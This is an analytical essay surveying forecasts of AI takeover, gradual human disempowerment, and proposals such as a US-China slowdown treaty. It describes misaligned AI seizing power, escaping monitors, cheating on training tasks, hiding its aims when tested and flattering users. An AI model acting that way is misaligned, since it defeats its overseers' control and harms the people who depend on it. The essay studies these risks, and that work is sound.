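Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and excludes cases where they acquire it through deals with people that they mostly keep. He then estimates the chance that small motives would save people from industrial expansion:

- The chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive is about 85%.
- The chance that a small motive fails to protect people, for example because AIs are racing each other, is about 20%.
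- Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

He raises this to about 75%, because some AIs would have stronger motives and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people. He then adds the other dangers:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
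| AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

Combining the three chances of extinction as if they were independent gives about 22%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points. Overall, he therefore expects about 50% of people to die on average.

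The outcomes in that average range from almost no deaths to the death of everyone. The average also depends on an unusual definition of death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains against their will so that they become someone very different, or if it replaces them with digital copies and they would object on reflection. He doesn't count people who agree to become digital copies. He defines extinction as the death of every human, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

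The most important input is the 85% chance that AIs would have some motive to keep people alive. A commenter on the notes accepts the general argument but puts the chance at no more than 10% to 15%, because developers who managed to make an AI care about real people would probably have avoided a takeover. With 15% instead of 85%, Greenblatt's first calculation gives only a 12% chance that industrial expansion would not kill a large share of people. Neither input comes from an experiment. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so his figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

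### Soares's reply

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. In reply to Christiano, he agreed that an AI with some concern for people might behave differently. But he thinks making a superintelligence care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely, at least if the concern has to survive while the AI grows more capable and reflects on its goals.

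Soares also doubts that an AI that cared about people would care about them as they are. A person who sets out to preserve a forest might decide to end its animals' suffering, and end up with something that only resembles the forest. An AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might likewise replace us with improved copies, which Soares would count as killing us. Christiano responds to this kind of argument that Soares is far too confident about the psychology of minds nobody has seen. Christiano could imagine putting the chance that an AI cares a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

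Soares acknowledged that humanity might survive in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer, and he thought it plausible that an AI would save our brain states and sell them to aliens. He did not claim high confidence that people would be gone. He had spent little time on these possibilities because his main concern was what happens to the rest of the universe.

Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Warnings of certain death, if they are false, therefore mislead the people they are meant to persuade, just as climate activists would if they said that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. This objection is reasonable however much one values the galaxies. Soares denied that his warnings were misleading, because he saw no plausible future after such a takeover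 that he wouldn't call death.

### What survival without control would be worth

Christiano and Greenblatt don't think their disagreement with Soares about deaths should change much in practice. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. He also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation. He told his Toronto audience that a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" even if people survived it. But he wrote in 2023 that a world under AI control might not be objectively terrible.

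How bad it would be to survive under an AI's control depends partly on what one compares it with. If an AI gave people a billionth of everything it could reach, Soares would count this as an almost total loss, because humanity could have made something wonderful of the rest. But a billionth could be a few galaxies, or dozens of stars for each person alive today, and people with that much could be far richer than anyone is now. Someone who mainly wants their children to live long and happy lives might think this future far better than extinction and almost as good as one in which people control the whole universe.

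Whether a takeover would kill everyone or only some people also affects the risk to people alive now. If the chance of a takeover in the next year is 10%, and a takeover kills half of all people on average, each person has about a 5% chance of dying from it. If a takeover always kills everyone, that chance is 10%. Both risks are far higher than most people would accept from a new technology, so even people who care only about their own survival would have good reason to prevent a takeover.

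Others, including Barnett, question whether human control matters so much. If AIs can have good lives, a future in which they hold most of the power could still contain a great deal of value. But intelligence alone doesn't guarantee such a future, and an AI that filled the universe with paperclips might create nothing of value to anyone.

Survival could also be worse than death. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might threaten to harm people to extract something from other agents who care about them. Even kind treatment would be insecure, because people couldn't enforce the AI's promises. If the AI changed its mind after a thousand good years, or built a successor that cared less, people would have no way to stop it.

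## Losing control by degrees, without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might give away their power to AI systems, without the rebellion that takeover scenarios involve. Firms, governments and households hand one job after another to AI because it does each job better or more cheaply, and every handover makes sense to whoever makes it. People may eventually have hardly any influence over what companies and governments do, even though they still own the companies and elect the governments.

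The argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people in order to function. A carmaker needs workers who are healthy and willing to turn up, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people some protection even from employers and rulers who care nothing for them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that protection, and that votes and purchases would then count for less too. AI would also make existing bad incentives more harmful, for example by helping companies profit from getting their customers addicted to something.

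### Three systems that need people

People influence the economy through their work and their spending. Workers can go on strike or refuse a task they think is wrong. Once AI does the work, they lose that power, and as labour's share of income falls, many also lose the wages that made companies compete for their custom. Companies would then produce more for whoever still had money, which might mostly be other companies buying chips and power stations. Managers would struggle to keep people in charge, even if they wanted to, because a company that waits for a person to approve each decision loses business to one that doesn't.

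A state needs people to carry out its orders as well as to pay for them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak documents or work slowly. A ruler with automated police and offices would not face such resistance. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration". He thinks it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

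Culture needs people because beliefs and customs spread from one person to another. Some harm the people who hold them, but a group shrinks if its customs stop it from working or raising children. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, have almost died out. If AI systems write most of what we read and provide much of our company, harmful ideas could keep spreading even if the people who hold them do badly.

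People often use one of these systems to correct another. Voters make the state restrain companies, and campaigners shame the state into helping people. That gets harder if all three stop responding to people at about the same time. Suppose a company that employs almost nobody lobbies for a law that lets AI run firms without human directors. The law makes the company richer, and the company spends some of the money persuading the public that human directors are old-fashioned, which makes the next such law easier to pass.

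### A state that stops living on wages

Suppose a country's workers earn $400 billion a year and its companies make profits of $200 billion. The state taxes wages at 25% and profits at 20%. AI companies then take over most of the work, so wages fall to $50 billion and profits rise to $1,000 billion.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 100 | 12.5 |
| Tax from profits | 40 | 200 |
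| Total revenue | 140 | 212.5 |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 10% | 10 | 1.25 |
| Extra revenue if profits rise by 10% | 4 | 20 |

A finance minister who cares only about revenue might have to choose between schools that would raise wages by 10% and power lines that would raise profits by 10%. Before the change, the minister would choose the schools, but afterwards the power lines would bring in sixteen times as much revenue as the schools.

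Citizens also have less bargaining power. A month-long general strike would once have cost the state about 6% of its annual revenue in lost wage taxes alone, but now it would cost about 0.5%. If five AI companies of equal size pay all the profit tax, any one of them can threaten to move abroad, which would cost the state 19% of its revenue.

The state could still afford to look after everyone. A 39% tax on profits would replace all the take-home pay that workers had lost and leave other public spending as it was. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) agree that AI erodes the traditional tax base as labour's share of income falls. They distinguish the normal return on capital, which investors need before they will invest, from "rents", which are any return above that. Taxing rents doesn't discourage investment. If investors would have built the AI companies for a profit of $600 billion, the other $400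 billion is rent, and the state could take the $390 billion it needs from that. The obstacle would be political, because the companies would resist the tax and citizens would have lost most of their means of insisting on it.

### The example of oil states

Some governments already get their money from something other than their citizens' work, such as oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to show what can happen when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. But oil states vary widely. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family grew rich on oil while much of the population stayed poor. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs but little say in government. Norway is still a democracy and saves its oil money in a public fund.

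Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, which suggests it matters a great deal who controls the state when the money arrives. But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals, army and oil industry, so it isn't evidence of how a democracy would treat citizens it didn't need.

Being needed doesn't always protect people, either. Qatar depends on foreign workers, who make up most of its population and have far fewer rights than its citizens. Slave owners also depended on the people they enslaved. People gain protection from their work mainly when they can refuse to do it.

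### Earlier versions of the story

Paul Christiano told a similar story six years before Kulveit and colleagues. In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that AI would make us much better at reaching goals we can measure quickly, but would help much less with the ones we care about. For example, trial and error can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants.

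The gap would widen as AI got better. Police departments that aimed to reduce complaints would at first prevent crime, and later hide their failures and intimidate people who complained. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world. People would notice such problems and choose better measures until the system became too complicated for anyone to correct. Countries that tried to stop would fall behind. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

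Christiano's story assumes that developers have failed to align AI. It also requires AI to spread widely through society before becoming overwhelmingly capable, and he wrote at the time that faster progress would make this less likely. If AI became overwhelmingly capable within a year or two, there would be little time for a slow decline.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, puts more of the blame on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) compares the danger to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He thinks competition between companies could similarly push people out of the economy, whichever company moves first.

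In Critch's story, companies buy software that can manage their staff, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until they can operate without anyone else. Their former workers retire on generous terms. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can easily sue them, because competition cases depend on whether consumers are worse off, and goods have never been cheaper. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs. The story ends the same way when Critch retells it with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate fast enough to keep up.

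Christiano doubted this. He asked why profits would stop reaching shareholders if each company's AI served them, and why an AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was going on. Critch replied that it would at first, but board meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to stop holding them. Each board would want the others to slow down too, but none would manage to arrange it.

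### How this could end in extinction

People who have lost their influence may still be alive and comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues think their situation could get worse, because an economy run by AI would also need the land and energy that people need. If operators of data centres and solar farms can outbid farmers for a field, it stops producing food. People could then be unable to afford food even if they were richer than ever by most measures.

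Suppose renting enough land to feed one person takes 1% of that person's income. If the person's income grows by 20% a year while rents double every year, the rent takes all of it after about nine years. Someone who owned the land would be safe from rising rents, but only as long as the state protected the title.

In Critch's version, which doesn't depend on prices, companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air. Machines can do without these, and nobody can stop the companies.

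On either route, people would have to fail to secure enough food, even though they would be desperate to get it. Even a weak government could reserve some farmland, and feeding everyone would take a tiny part of such a vast economy. Extinction would follow only if no government, company or wealthy owner still had both the power and the wish to feed people. It is therefore much less likely than poverty or powerlessness, though a state that had come to depend on its AI companies might be slow to confront them.

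### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, made the most detailed case against the thesis in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people will stop earning wages but doesn't think they will lose their economic power. If AI systems are property, everything they earn goes to their human owners, who can have other AI systems invest it. Even if AIs were allowed to keep wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax the rest.

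One reply is that people would then depend on the state far more than they do now. Someone who can work will still eat if they lose their savings, but someone who lives on dividends may not, so it matters a great deal how secure property has been in the past. Kulveit adds that ownership can become a formality. Britain still collects taxes in the name of its king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. But Charles I was executed after losing a war over such powers, and James II was deposed, so the history of the monarchy looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss of control.

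Voters could also elect a government that taxed the owners and redistributed the money, and most would have good reason to, having lost their wages. This is a strong objection as long as elections still decide who governs. But the state would no longer depend on voters in any other way, and a government with automated police could ignore an election more safely than one that needed human police to obey.

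Davidson also points out that aligned AI would warn its users. The few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies would have truthful, superhuman advisers, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He can't see how they would all end up powerless. He guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

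A warning helps only if someone can act on it, and the boards in Critch's scenario ignore theirs because they fear their rivals. Kulveit also questions whom the AI would serve. A tax office's AI might be aligned with the tax office, and a government full of such systems could run smoothly while its ministers only signed documents. Still, Davidson seems right that leaders who could foresee this loss of control would try to prevent it, at least for themselves. Their success may make little difference to everyone else, who would depend on the kindness of a few dozen people. It matters more for the risk of extinction, because those few dozen would want to stay alive.

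Davidson finds one version of gradual loss of control more plausible than he expected. In it, about twenty leading companies sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. The systems flatter their users, who come to believe that it's fine for AIs to spend resources on their own projects, and the people who object gradually fall behind. He doubts this could last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

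He adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. But people would meanwhile be losing their bargaining power, so they might be least able to act by the time they understood the problem well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while wearing down the institutions around it. If those institutions collapsed, the chip factories and power grids that AI needs might fail too.

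### Searching for a good outcome

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people still have, require human oversight of important decisions, and tax AI revenue to support people. They also suggest giving everyone an AI delegate that could represent their interests at the speed of other AI systems.

On 14 July 2025 Kulveit, Duvenaud and two of their co-authors held a workshop on what a stable and good world after AGI might look like. Schaeffer (2025) took notes on the opening talk in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. The speaker, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, asked whether goodness can compete. He imagined "locusts", beings that use everything they can get to multiply as fast as possible. Anyone with other values is at a disadvantage, because aligning AI takes time and money and decent people refuse to do some profitable things.

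How much this matters depends on the size of the disadvantage. If locusts and decent people start with equal wealth, and the locusts' grows by 10% a year and everyone else's by 9%, the locusts own about 71% of the total after a century. If the others' wealth grows by 9.9%, the locusts own only 52%. Christiano argued in his exchange with Critch that preserving human values would be a very small disadvantage. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead early on.

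Another speaker, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, argued from history that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI answered with a model in which two competing states can both keep looking after their citizens. The United States and China lead in AI, so a two-state model has some basis, though it leaves out competition between companies.

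The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes several speakers' practical proposals. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested filling the internet with examples of AI behaving well, so that future models would learn from them as children learn from fables. Aviv Ovadya wanted to strengthen democracy with AI delegates and new ways for large numbers of people to reach agreement. Beatrice Erkers described a future in which countries agree to limit AI agents and use AI mainly as a tool. Steinhardt's idea might improve the character of AI systems, but it wouldn't stop companies from competing to replace people with them. Ovadya's and Erkers's ideas address that problem more directly, but they would need political support to work.

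In his *summary of our workshop on post agi outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive AGI. The best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He worried that the workshop would make outsiders think experts had the problem under control.

### Growth as the wrong goal

Kulveit and colleagues assume that the economy serves people fairly well today. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the economy is already misaligned. They belong to the "post-growth" school, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of GDP growth. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too, and that a superintelligence with that goal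 might treat people as raw material.

They would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single aim to the extreme. An economy run this way would try to give everyone enough food, housing and education while staying within limits on emissions and water use. They also propose caps on data centres' energy use, collective ownership of AI laboratories, and a preference for AI tools over AI agents.

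Some researchers would rather guarantee people jobs than pay them a basic income, because a basic income might leave them without a purpose. In their analysis of 417 occupations, the jobs that looked easiest to automate in 2013 tended to be the least satisfying. That pattern weakens or even reverses with estimates from 2023, because AI now threatens satisfying jobs such as teaching and therapy.

The claim that AI will adopt growth as a goal is the weakest part of the argument. Companies train their models to write code and answer questions, and nobody rewards a model for raising GDP. Critch gives a better reason for the same worry, which is that competition can favour companies that expand, whatever goals their AI systems have.

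Resource caps would directly address the danger that AI might outbid people for land and energy. A legal limit on how much farmland data centres and solar farms could take would protect the food supply however rich their owners became. But the state would have to enforce that limit against its largest taxpayers, while countries without such a limit grew faster. O'Neill and colleagues therefore want the world to govern AI as a commons, which would require rival powers to agree on limits and keep to them.

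## Coexistence by slowing down and aligning AI first

Limits on AI work only if rival powers agree on them and can check that the others comply. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by the team behind *AI 2027*, details how the United States and China might do this. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call the scenario Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that they put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%. He would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

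### The agreement

*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a scenario in which a US president proposes a deal to China in 2029, when AI is about a year from automating AI research. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to see what the other's chips are doing. This is relatively easy because AI research needs enormous data centres and only a few factories make the chips. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and send inspectors to the factories to follow new ones. The planners think they could account for about 98.5% of existing chips.

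Companies then stop training new models for about six months. Engineers convert existing data centres so that they can still serve customers but can't do large training runs, and builders put up new centres for training. From then on, companies must publish what happens in the training centres, including each model's design and how it was aligned. Customers' conversations stay private. Companies also keep secret the weights of finished models, the billions of numbers that make up a model, so that terrorists can't copy one and remove its safety training.

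The deal mainly forbids an intelligence explosion. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. A government that dislikes what it sees abroad can complain, bargain or threaten tariffs. As a last resort, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. The United States might build its new ones in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could seize them without firing missiles at either country's home territory. Alternatively, each chip might need a code sent regularly by the rival country to keep working.

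Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". He wants it because companies would accumulate chips while the deal lasted. If compute doubled every year, they would have 16 times as much after four years, and a race to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might then take only a month. Destroying the new chips would put both sides roughly back where they started.

### The years spent on alignment

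From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared limit on AI's abilities in steps. In the mid-2030s, they stop once AI matches the best human experts in every profession. They plan to use this AI to solve alignment before anyone builds something smarter.

People have to control these systems before they can trust them. AI systems from rival companies monitor everything each system does, while testers keep trying to get past the monitors. Data centres' connections to the outside world are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Alexander adds that people should be ready to trade with any AI that escapes or nearly escapes, which is similar to what Salib and Goldstein recommend for AIs of moderate power.

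Researchers then try to make the systems honest. More time would help with some ordinary problems. Some of the coding tasks that companies train models on are impossible, so a model can get a reward only by cheating. A company in a race may not stop to remove all of these tasks. Developers may also find that AI works more efficiently when it reasons in internal codes that people can't read. Without a race, they could keep the reasoning in plain language even if this took five times as much computing.

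By this stage the AI might behave honestly in every test but still fail in a situation nobody had foreseen. Kokotajlo thinks it would be reliable enough to do research. A billion such systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might find a more reliable solution within a few years, perhaps a new kind of AI whose behaviour people could prove things about. If they don't find one, governments can extend the pause.

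Kokotajlo says that MIRI's researchers expect Plan A to fail earlier, when officials approve an AI that only seems aligned. He also thinks this is the most likely way for the plan to fail, especially in its first years, when regulators have the least experience. Overall, he expects that people in the real world will not solve alignment in time.

Around 2040 in the story, governments become confident enough to give aligned AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. Elected leaders and party officials still run ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon after. Alexander says the timing is mainly to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it. People might be unable to take back control of the weapons, so a mistake about alignment at this point could be permanent.

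### The economy on the way

Plan A's economy grows faster than any in history, even though AI progress has slowed. Output rises by about 85% a year by 2032–33, while capital in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios grows by at most 18% a year in the long run. Plan A treats expert-level AI systems, and later robots, as extra workers whose number doubles once or twice a year as factories make more of them. If AI workers start at 1% of the human workforce and double every year, they match it after about seven years. Soon after, most of the economy grows nearly as fast as they do.

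Governments find this alarming and limit the number of chips and robots, which holds growth to about one doubling a year. Companies buy permits to own them, and the money goes to citizens as a dividend. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, but almost everyone is richer than before. The authors predict that foreigners will receive less than Americans, but don't recommend it.

Alexander gives the dividend as $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. In 2035, Americans alone would receive over $500 trillion, more than fifteen times today's US economy. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, but an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in that time, so most of the increase would have to come from something else, perhaps the way the planners adjust for falling prices. If the true 2035 figure were a hundredth of Alexander's, or $16,000,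 the dividend might still be enough to live on.

Kokotajlo expects the social changes to be "very bewildering and scary". *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, describes the story as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. It predicts that the real future will be harder for people to understand.

### Amodei's targeted rules

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that Plan A would slow down. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that "powerful AI" could be only one or two years away. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

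Amodei doesn't think it would necessarily choose to. The argument that training on many tasks will teach AI to seek power assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a range of humanlike characters from their training text. In one experiment, Claude cheated on its training tasks after being told not to, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would show them the flaws in the tasks. Amodei takes such results as evidence that misalignment is a real danger but not inevitable.

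He proposes four defences:

- Companies train an AI's character, using a written constitution that explains the reasons for its values.
- Researchers learn to read the AI's internal workings, since it may behave well only when it knows that someone is testing it.
- Companies monitor their models in use and publish the problems they find.
- Governments require this openness by law, as California and New York have begun to do, and pass stricter rules if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

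Amodei wants to begin with light rules because heavy ones could waste money and provoke a backlash, and because the people who doubt the danger might be right. This works if clear evidence arrives early enough for lawmakers to act on it. But a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, and legislatures are slow compared with Amodei's timetable. In early 2026 he thought it feasible to train Claude within the year to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. The break-ins that summer suggest this was harder than he hoped.

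### Futures without autonomous general AI

Beatrice Erkers, who spoke at the 2025 workshop on life after AGI, has presented two futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence, so aligning one is unnecessary. In the "tool AI" future, countries allow very capable AI for particular jobs but restrict systems that are both general and able to act on their own. A hospital might use one program to read scans and another to design drugs, while doctors decide what to do with the results. People would keep more of their jobs and bargaining power.

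In her decentralised future, many communities and small companies run their own AI, and governments invest heavily in technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and early warning of epidemics. No single system or owner becomes strong enough to dominate the rest. In Plan A, Kokotajlo also relies on stronger defences to stop terrorists who use AI.

Each approach needs different things to go right:

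| Approach | Technically | Politically | Economically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Inspectors can find nearly all the chips, and people can control expert-level AI until they have aligned it | The United States and China keep the deal for a decade, through changes of leader | Governments share out the proceeds once most people have lost their jobs |
| Amodei's approach | Alignment methods improve as fast as AI does | Lawmakers tighten the rules before a disaster | Companies keep spending on safety while they compete |
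| Tool AI | Specialised systems are useful enough and hard to turn into agents | Countries restrict autonomous general AI together | Companies give up the savings from replacing whole jobs |
| Decentralised AI | Defence keeps up with attack | No government or company seizes control | Small developers can afford to compete with large ones |

A future with only tool AI was easier to imagine before companies began selling agents. A programmer can turn a general chatbot into an agent by letting it run commands and feeding the results back to it. To keep AI a tool, governments would now have to take away agents that many businesses depend on.

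Decentralisation has a different weakness. Amodei doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways, perhaps from only a few base models, so they could all fail in the same way. He also fears that AI could help a disturbed person make a biological weapon, which would be very hard to defend against. Shared flaws would also weaken Plan A, which relies on AI systems from different companies to catch one another's misbehaviour.

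### Whether the limits would hold

An agreement based on counting chips can't stop people from finding better algorithms. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips in 2030 and that researchers halve the number every year. By 2040 it would take about 100, and inspectors couldn't find every group of 100 chips. Alexander accepts this and treats the point when small clusters become dangerous as the deadline for alignment work. Plan A also encourages companies to improve AI with larger training runs rather than new methods, and they have less reason to look for new methods if they must publish them. But publishing also gives each discovery to anyone with a hidden cluster.

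States might cheat from the start. The planners imagine the Chinese Communist Party hiding smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. They calculate that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to reach a dangerous level. The actual time depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The hidden project would take about 66 years to do what everyone else could do in one if research speed is proportional to the number of chips, but about eight years if it is proportional to the square root of that number.

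Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to get there within months. That is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race. But it also means the deal is most likely to fail if AI can improve very fast, which is when people would need it most.

Tom Davidson doubts that the threat to destroy data centres would deter anyone. A country that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own, and with them much of its economy. If a new US president announced that American companies had found a safe path to superintelligence, China might think this probably true and decide not to ruin itself over a small risk. Kokotajlo admits that this could happen. The threat would also become less believable every year, as both economies came to depend more on the chips.

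Davidson would instead ban new data centres and let algorithms improve, so that there would be no stockpile of chips to use if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but points out that people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break alignment methods than larger numbers of an existing kind.

A complete shutdown would avoid many of these problems, along with the social upheaval. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to the idea but expects a shutdown to collapse eventually, before alignment research has made enough progress. Arms control agreements have a mixed record. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years, but the START treaties limited American and Russian weapons for much longer before the last one expired in 2026.

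The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play presidents, company heads and the AI itself. About ten of them began with both countries wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But roughly two of the ten still ended in an AI takeover. In those games, governments limited computing but didn't learn much about alignment before a new administration removed the limits. The games are useful for finding political mistakes, but they provide little evidence about whether alignment would work, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned.

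### Lives lost to delay

A slowdown also delays the medicines that AI might discover. In Plan A, expert-level AI arrives about five years later than it otherwise would. About 60 million people die every year, so if such AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, the delay would lead to some 30 million more deaths. Alexander also worries that a longer wait gives people more time to start a nuclear war or release an engineered plague.

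He replies that the useful discoveries can come before superintelligence. He expects expert-level AI to cure cancer by 2035, and contrasts this with an uncontrolled race that ends with tiny robots consuming the solar system in 2033. His argument is less convincing if a shutdown lasts several decades or if alignment turns out to be easy.

### Who would control the agreement

Plan A would let two governments decide how capable everyone's AI may become, with other countries as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A president who wanted to become a dictator could use powers meant for safety to punish rivals or favour a loyal company.

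Kokotajlo answers that a race would concentrate power far more, because whoever reached superintelligence first might dominate everyone else. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would have similar AI, and the public could check whether a developer had secretly trained its AI to serve one person. He doesn't claim that this is enough. In one war game, people aligned the AI, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Exposing such a plan through published training records would help only while courts, soldiers or voters could still stop it.

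### Whether the two governments would agree

*Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms by publishing them but keep its lead in chips. Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders don't yet take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds if they saw that they were losing the race. China would also need to know where its own chips were, including smuggled ones, before it could prove its compliance.

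Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. For example, the government could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by a quarter to a half. It might slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones.

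Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that any major deal with China seemed unlikely. But he expects that once politicians are frightened enough by AI, they will consider measures they now rule out. In the war games, the two governments quite often agree to shut AI down, usually after an AI has escaped and a shutdown is too late to help.

Real governments may also have less time than those in the story, where the deal begins in 2029. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

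## Whether trade protects the weaker party

If governments fail to slow AI down, people may have to rely on having something AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would give AIs the right to trade partly for this reason. In Thompson's model, the AI that taxes people spares them because it wants what they will produce. Both arguments draw on David Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage, which is correct but proves less than many people think. It shows that even a producer who is worse at everything can gain from trade.

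### Designs and meals

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make one design or one meal. To make a meal, the AI gives up 10 designs, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in meals, despite being a hundred times slower at making them.

Now suppose ten people work alongside the AI, which has to supply 10 meals an hour to its customers. The people and the AI agree to trade 5 designs for each meal.

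| | What the AI has after an hour | What the ten people have after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 meals and 900 designs | 10 designs |
| Trade | 10 meals and 950 designs | 50 designs |

The same proof works for other numbers. If the AI gives up *a* designs to make a meal and the person gives up *b*, with *b* smaller than *a*, they can trade at any rate of *p* designs per meal between *b* and *a*. The AI then saves *a* − *p* designs on each meal, and the person gains *p* − *b*. Making the AI a thousand times better at both tasks doesn't change these gains, because it still gives up 10 designs to make a meal.

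### The worker's upkeep

People also need food and somewhere to live. Suppose the AI could produce 12 designs by running more computers with the land and energy that support a person for an hour of work. It will give at most 10 designs for the meal the person makes in that hour, because making the meal itself would mean giving up only 10, so someone who rents the land can't earn enough to keep it.

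The theorem of comparative advantage still holds, because both sides gain from trading as long as the person is alive. But it assumes that both sides continue to exist, and it doesn't guarantee that the person will earn a living wage or survive.

Buying the meal saves the AI 36 seconds, but the land and energy would run it for another 43 seconds. If designs became ten times as valuable, the most the person could earn and the rent would both rise tenfold. Better AI makes the person's position worse, because an AI that cooks twice as fast saves only 18 seconds by buying the meal, and one that uses less energy gets more than 43 seconds from the same land.

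Someone who owns the land can stay on it whatever the AI offers. An owner with twice as much land as they need could rent out half for up to 12 designs an hour, which is more than they could earn by working. Owning land can therefore protect people even when their wages don't, provided that someone enforces their property rights. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), nobody enforces them, and most people starve as solar panels replace farms.

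### Smith's argument from scarce chips

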